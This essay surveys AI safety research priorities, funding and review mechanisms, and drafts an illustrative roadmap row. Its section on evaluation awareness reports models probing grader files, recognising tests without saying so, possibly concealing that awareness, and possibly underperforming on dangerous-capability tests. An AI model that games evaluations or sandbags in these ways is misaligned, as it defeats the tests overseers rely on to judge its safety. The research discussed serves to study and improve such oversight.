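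The catalogue lists work that people are doing, whether or not anyone has called it a priority, so it is useful for checking what happened to old plans. The entry on OpenAI, for example, records that the company has no public alignment agenda and that the Superalignment team, announced in 2023, has no named successor.

The catalogue is rightly called "shallow". Its compilers say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They use only public information and admit that they mostly capture work on problems researchers already know how to write papers about, so the catalogue probably misses early ideas that their inventors have discussed only with colleagues. It also leaves out security, misuse, policy and resilience, so it can't be used to track the nine items on societal resilience in the second Singapore Consensus.

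The catalogue does show where activity is concentrated. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* counts 24 research programmes on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on corrigibility, so people were still working on corrigibility in 2025, a year before the subject lost its place in the Consensus. But all 24 programmes could be stuck while one of the six is about to succeed, and a reader has to open the links to find out.

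Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers came second in the IAPS survey, but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists only six papers on weapons of mass destruction under *Evals*, compared with 34 on tests of general capabilities. Secrecy probably explains some of the difference, because a detailed account of how a model failed such a test could help a terrorist. A funder would have to ask the companies and government institutes what they are doing before deciding that the subject is neglected.

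The same caution applies to an older count from IAPS. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| How models work internally | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety tests | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, unlearning and model organisms | 11 |
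| Safety of several interacting systems | 0 |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

They also considered which subjects the companies had a commercial reason to study. Better human feedback makes a chatbot more pleasant to use as well as safer, so its lead is no surprise. They expected model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting systems to progress slowly without outside funding. They did not include control in this list, and by 2025 Arb Research listed all three companies among those working on it. A review should detect this kind of change, although the comparison is rough because they and Arb Research sorted the research differently. The first version of the paper count also missed some relevant papers because of a programming error.

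The International AI Safety Report could be a more authoritative record of progress. If one edition describes a safeguard as unreliable and a later one as dependable, readers can see the improvement. But the report isn't organised around the Singapore list, so someone would have to match its findings to the list's 44 items. Bengio chairs the report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus, so the people who could do the matching already know each other.

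The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led project, shows what a repeated check with fixed questions might look like. It scores 24 countries on 22 indicators of how prepared they are to govern advanced AI, and the researchers plan to make the report annual. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which is a useful baseline for the Consensus's item on shared incident reporting. However, the indicators concern laws and institutions, while the Consensus is mostly about research.

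### Whether anyone took up the priorities

A priority document could succeed without any review if funders and researchers acted on it. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, an invitation from Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and Singapore AI Safety Hub to a workshop on the first edition, promised participants influence over priorities that "will guide funding and policy decisions across the world". Clear cases of a priority document guiding such decisions are hard to find, even in Singapore.

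In January 2026 the Singapore government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The speech that included the announcement, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026), mentions the Consensus when describing a meeting with Bengio but doesn't connect it with the funding. Her ministry's press release, *Singapore Invests Over S$1 Billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (MDDI, 2026), lists responsible AI as one of four priorities for basic research and doesn't mention the Consensus. The plan may still fund some of the research the Consensus covers, since "responsible AI" is broad enough to include much of it.

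AI Singapore announced an earlier programme, the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the conference that produced the Consensus. The call offered up to S$1.2 million per project and included the theme "Control of Agents", with alignment, safety and evaluation among the topics. It overlaps considerably with the Consensus, but given the dates, the overlap is not evidence that the call was a response to it.

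Other funders cite their own documents. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals in 2026 for grants of up to $5 million and described the call as "grounded in our Research Agenda". That agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, drew on advice from experts in universities, companies and non-profits. Schmidt Sciences also joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and others in a $10 million fund for research on interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites three papers as inspiration for the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation.

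This last subject shows how hard it is to trace influence. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it in 2024 and suggested that it would need outside funding. The IAPS respondents ranked every area under that heading in the top 30 in early 2025, and outside funding arrived in 2026. Any of these publications may have helped, but AI agents were also spreading quickly, and funders could have noticed the problem themselves.

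Even an explicit citation would be weak evidence that a priority document influenced research. O'Brien and colleagues cite the first Consensus and recommend it to readers who want to set research priorities. But all the responses to their survey were in by 4 March 2025, more than seven weeks before the Singapore meeting, so the Consensus can't have affected the ranking. Researchers often add such citations after they have decided what to do, to help persuade readers or funders that the subject matters.

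Sometimes existing research influences the priority lists. Bengio and others published a version of the goal-free overseer in 2024, before the first Consensus listed it. The Alignment Project's later grant to LawZero for similar work could easily have happened without the list.

The use of the Anwar survey is better documented. O'Brien and colleagues explain that they took their first set of research areas mainly from it, then revised the set with help from about 15 experts. Delaney and colleagues also consulted it, along with the surveys by Amodei and Hendrycks, in choosing their categories. These surveys have at least influenced how others divide up the field, which is a smaller achievement than changing what researchers work on.

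To show that the Consensus changed research, someone would need to know what funders would have done without it. A funder could record its provisional choices before reading the document and its final choices afterwards. Outsiders could use later editions of the Shallow review to compare how the number of research programmes changed for topics that stayed on the list in 2026 and for similar topics that were dropped. If work on corrigibility declined after July 2026 while work on comparable subjects held steady, its omission from the list might be the reason, but the contributors may also have dropped it because they saw interest fading.

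## Whether a roadmap suits AI safety research

Nobody has shown that lists of priorities change what researchers do, so a stricter document may be worth trying. A roadmap would add targets, owners and regular reviews. Some people who work on AI safety want something like this, but there are serious reasons to think the format suits chips better than AI.

### What a roadmap would add

A list of research problems can describe each one well and still omit a step that connects two of them. Suppose one group develops a reliable test for deception in AI models, and another persuades a parliament to make such tests compulsory. If nobody has worked out how outsiders can run the test on a company's secret model, the law will achieve little. A planner who works backwards from the desired result, as Garcia and Bray did for their energy-efficient car, has a good chance of noticing the missing step.

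*What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of the testing firm Apollo Research, expresses concern about the lack of detailed public plans. According to the post, AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. If companies have plans for that situation but keep them private, outsiders can't check them for flaws.

Some gaps can be found without a roadmap. Delaney and colleagues counted papers by subject and found two subjects with no company papers. But counting works only for subjects that somebody has already named. A roadmap works backwards from an end point, which planners must first be able to describe. AISI can describe one for a single agent that must not leak data, but nobody can yet do so for AI safety as a whole, so a roadmap would probably have to start with a few well-defined parts of the field.

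A second argument comes from the forum post *AI safety milestones*, which argues that plans for governing AI should depend on which technical tools exist or soon will. Its examples are a way to measure how dangerous a model's abilities are and a tool that shows whether a model is trying to deceive people. An official drafting a law that takes effect in 2028 needs to know whether such tools will be ready by then.

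A wrong date could mislead the official more than no date. A supplier who trusted the semiconductor roadmap's original date for larger wafers would have built machines years too early. The ITRS colours reduce this risk somewhat, since officials could rely on yellow dates and treat red ones as warnings.

Dates also make it obvious when a plan is in trouble, as with OpenAI's Superalignment team. But planners who fear embarrassment may choose targets they can't miss. ARIA's second plan for Safeguarded AI was harder to fail than its first. It would help if the people who set the targets didn't also have to meet them.

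### Many measures, and models that recognise a test

AI safety has no single measure of progress like the feature size of chips. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones, and may be no harder to steal. *Safety timelines*, a forum post on measuring progress in AI safety, predicts "many metrics to track".

The semiconductor roadmap continued without a single shared measure from 2007. The ITRS editors required only the year of first production at the top of each table and let each working group choose which product dimensions to plan by. An AI safety roadmap could likewise use separate measures for cybersecurity and honesty. But the chip planners had by then relied on a shared measure for 15 years, and most of its replacements were still lengths that an engineer could check with a good microscope. Many AI safety topics don't have even one measure that researchers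 trust.

Publishing a measure also encourages people to game it. *Safety timelines* still argues for published measures, citing ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) and CASP (a contest in predicting protein shapes) as benchmarks that advanced their fields. CASP's organisers use proteins whose shapes nobody has published, so contestants can't look up the answers. AI testers can also keep their questions secret.

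Keeping test questions secret stops a company from training its model on them, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader was checking for. Chipmakers never had this problem, because measuring a wire doesn't change its width.

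### Disagreement about the dangers

People who want AI to be safe may disagree about which harms to prevent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate research silos with different intellectual traditions. It traces the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with human extinction. A researcher who worries mainly about discrimination by today's systems could reasonably say that a roadmap from the safety tradition schedules work on the wrong problem.

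People within the safety tradition also disagree deeply. According to the paper's summary of his view, Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable. Someone who believes this has little use for a timetable for improving those methods and would probably rather stop development.

The ITRS could record part of such a disagreement, because its red category included values that the experts thought the industry would never reach. But the colours showed whether something was possible, and the chip planners already agreed that smaller features were worth having. To rank the items, AI safety researchers would first have to agree on what is worth having. They need much less agreement to report each item's status or review an old list. A roadmap could also begin with work that several camps need. Tests that predict how a model behaves in real use are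 valuable whether one fears discrimination, terrorism or loss of control.

### Unusual ideas in a fast-moving field

A shared plan can concentrate money on a few projects. American astronomers rank future projects every ten years in a "decadal survey". A review halfway through one of these decades found that the top-ranked projects had produced outstanding breakthroughs, but were becoming so expensive that they put pressure on medium-sized projects that were also high priorities (Thomas 2016, *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*).

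The ITRS made some room for unusual ideas by giving experimental devices their own chapter. A subgroup on new materials for these devices did well enough to become a full working group in 2007. An AI safety roadmap could include a similar chapter without deadlines, though funders would still have to pay for the work it describes.

Unusual ideas don't necessarily do better without a plan. AI companies had no common roadmap when Delaney and colleagues counted their safety papers, yet by far the most common subject was human feedback, which the companies also had a commercial reason to study. Commercial interest can crowd out other research just as a committee writing a roadmap can, but the committee has to publish its choices.

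The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. Yearly updates like the ITRS's would have been too slow for ARIA's machine learning award, which AI progress overtook within months. A six-month cycle like DARPA's would help. Planners can also tie a deadline to a level of AI capability, so that the deadline comes sooner if AI advances faster than expected.

Proposed solutions tend to go out of date sooner than the problems they address. The problem of side effects, for example, outlasted the kind of agent researchers had in mind in 2016. A roadmap that specifies the result and leaves the method open should therefore last longer than one that schedules a particular technique.

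### Secrets and competition law

Describing accurately where each problem stands would require information that AI companies keep private. The chip industry had a similar difficulty with factory capacity. Its American trade association collected figures from manufacturers with an estimated 90% or more of the world's capacity, and the ITRS editors printed the totals for each range of feature sizes. AI companies could pool figures such as how often their monitoring catches an agent breaking its rules. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and if three took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and make a good guess at the other two.

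Rival governments have more to hide. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. A roadmap requires only coordination. China and the United States could agree that a certain test should exist by a certain date, and each could develop its own version without showing it to the other. Working separately also avoids some of the delays of joint projects. Bucknall and colleagues note that the international fusion project ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to overtake it.

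Competition law might be an obstacle for companies, depending on what they agree to. If several developers promised each other not to release a model until some safeguard was ready, a regulator might see that as an agreement to restrict competition. A common target date for a testing method seems much less risky, especially if no company commits to meeting it. The ITRS, the semiconductor industry's roadmap, took this approach, and American chip companies also had limited legal immunity for joint research. AI companies would need legal advice on whether anything similar would protect them.

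### One row of a roadmap for AI safety

These objections are easier to judge in a specific case. The second Singapore Consensus has an item on managing evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The table below turns that item into a roadmap row for illustration. Nobody has proposed these entries, and the number in the target is invented.

| Part of the row | Illustrative entry |
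|---|---|
| Measure | The difference between how often a model breaks its safety rules in tests and in comparable real use |
| Target | At most one percentage point |
| Trigger | Before a developer lets the model supervise other AI systems without human checks |
| Status | Yellow for the measure, red for the solution |
| Owner | AISI assesses progress, and each developer delivers the result |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognise tests. It uses 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. A model sees one record at a time and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI. If four of five answers point to a test, the record scores 0.8. The model's overall result is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than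 a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that always scores tests higher than real use gets 1.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors. However, the scores depend on the method. Questions chosen to suit one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models (0.89 and 0.83). The AI system that produced the records of real use also affects the scores, because every model rated those written by Claude as more lifelike. Li and colleagues correct for both problems.

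The method assumes that models answer truthfully and can't correct for dishonesty. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this assumption. A model that concealed its awareness would look like one that had none, so a target for lower scores could reward concealment.

Recognising a test also isn't harmful in itself. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of how well 37 open-weight models spot tests, how much their behaviour changes, and how far researchers can control the effect. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A planner who wants consistent behaviour should therefore measure behaviour directly, which is why the illustrative row does so.

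That is difficult too. In one of their experiments, 35 models received harmful requests with different introductions:

| What the models were told | Average share of requests they complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The models miss the target if planners compare the second row with the first, a difference of 4.8 points, but just meet it if they compare the second row with the third, a difference of one point. Neither comparison is quite right, since telling a model that a situation is real doesn't make it real. Some individual models also changed much more than the averages, by up to 44 points.

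A better comparison would use a company's conversations with customers. Li and colleagues had to rely on public sources, which they think are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

Researchers don't agree on what to aim for. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, all meant to make models less aware that they are being tested, including more realistic tests, training that reveals less about how testers work, and suppressing the awareness inside the model. *A framework for eval awareness* suggests that high awareness might be acceptable if the model is bad at recognising real use, because it would then never know when it could safely misbehave. The post also considers whether a model could behave consistently even when it knows it is being tested.

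They also disagree about how much the problem matters. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, which suggests that ordinary tests make some models look safer than they are. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. If that study measured the right thing, the other 20 already meet the illustrative target. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites a finding by Knecht and others that models' explicit remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do.

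A gap of one percentage point may be far too large. Suppose a model never breaks its rules in tests but does so in one of every 10,000 real conversations. The gap is only 0.01 percentage points, yet ten million conversations would include about 1,000 violations. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 real conversations with no violations. That much testing might be reasonable for help with biological weapons but excessive for rude jokes, so planners would have to agree on a separate target for each kind of harm.

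A deadline triggered by a model's capabilities could be circular. If the deadline arrives when a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous skills, a model that recognises the test might underperform and never trigger it. The illustrative row avoids this by tying the deadline to a decision by the developer. People can observe whether a company has put a model in charge of supervising other models without having to trust the model's answers, though outsiders would need some access to the company to find out.

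Researchers could fill in the status today, and red is a fair rating for evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that the methods for handling the problem are not yet in place and that awareness is becoming harder to detect. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, behaved as though it recognised a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

Agreeing on a number would be much harder. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which the same model reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. The rates evidently depend on the test. Rating the measure yellow is also debatable, since it assumes that researchers will work out how to compare tests with real use.

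AISI would be a natural choice of owner to assess progress, because two of its researchers helped to develop EvalDetectBench. Naming an owner would be easy but might not be enough. Only the developers can change their models, and AISI can't compel them to share the records of real use that it would need.

Most of the row's problems come from the measure and the target. Planners could still publish the row with a blank target, a red status and AISI as the assessor. Readers would learn that nobody can yet say how much of a gap is acceptable, and a later edition could report whether this had changed.

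### How astronomers rank their projects

The decadal surveys in astronomy show how a field can plan without tables of yearly targets. A committee of leading scientists recommends and ranks projects for the next ten years. The 2010 survey ranked WFIRST, a telescope for studying dark energy and planets around other stars, first among large space missions, according to Space Daily. The latest survey, Astro2020, released in late 2021, recommends that NASA launch one "probe" mission each decade for no more than $1.5 billion, according to SpaceNews. Prices make a ranking more useful because a funder can see how much money would be left for the second project after funding the first.

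About halfway through the decade, another committee reviews progress. Fienberg (2016), in *Midterm Assessment of Astrophysics Decadal Survey Released*, reports that the committee for the 2010 survey found remarkable discoveries, but also that unforeseen constraints had slowed work towards some of the goals. By then, WFIRST had changed to include larger infrared detectors and an instrument that blocks a star's light so that astronomers can photograph its planets.

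A similar check on Astro2020 is under way. NASA's *Call for Experts* (2026) invited suggestions for committee members until 13 July. According to the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy*, the committee will compare the work of three government agencies with the survey's recommendations, taking into account the budgets the agencies received. It is not allowed to change the survey's scientific priorities. Such a rule stops reviewers from quietly dropping an awkward item, the way the second Singapore Consensus dropped corrigibility.

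The astronomers can work this way because a few agencies pay for most of the large projects. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy sponsored Astro2020 and are now sponsoring the review of it, so the ranking goes largely to people who can act on it. AI safety has no such group of funders. Companies pay for much of the research themselves, and no scientific committee can tell them how to spend the money.

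Astronomers can also estimate the cost of a project or a part, such as a telescope mirror, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Nobody can estimate the cost of solving corrigibility, because nobody knows what a solution would look like. The IAPS survey came closest to such an estimate by asking what extra money would achieve in each research area, but its respondents often disagreed.

A ten-year cycle is also far too long for AI. A survey published at the same time as Astro2020 would have fixed its priorities about a year before ChatGPT appeared. AI safety planners would need a cycle of perhaps two years, and their reviewers should be free to recommend dropping an item if they explain why.

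Public funders could still try a smaller version. AISI, the National Science Foundation and Singapore's government could jointly commission a ranking of priorities for the research they fund, and each could promise to respond to it in writing. The halfway check would take even less effort, since a few volunteers could ask researchers in each area what happened to the items on an old list and publish the answers.
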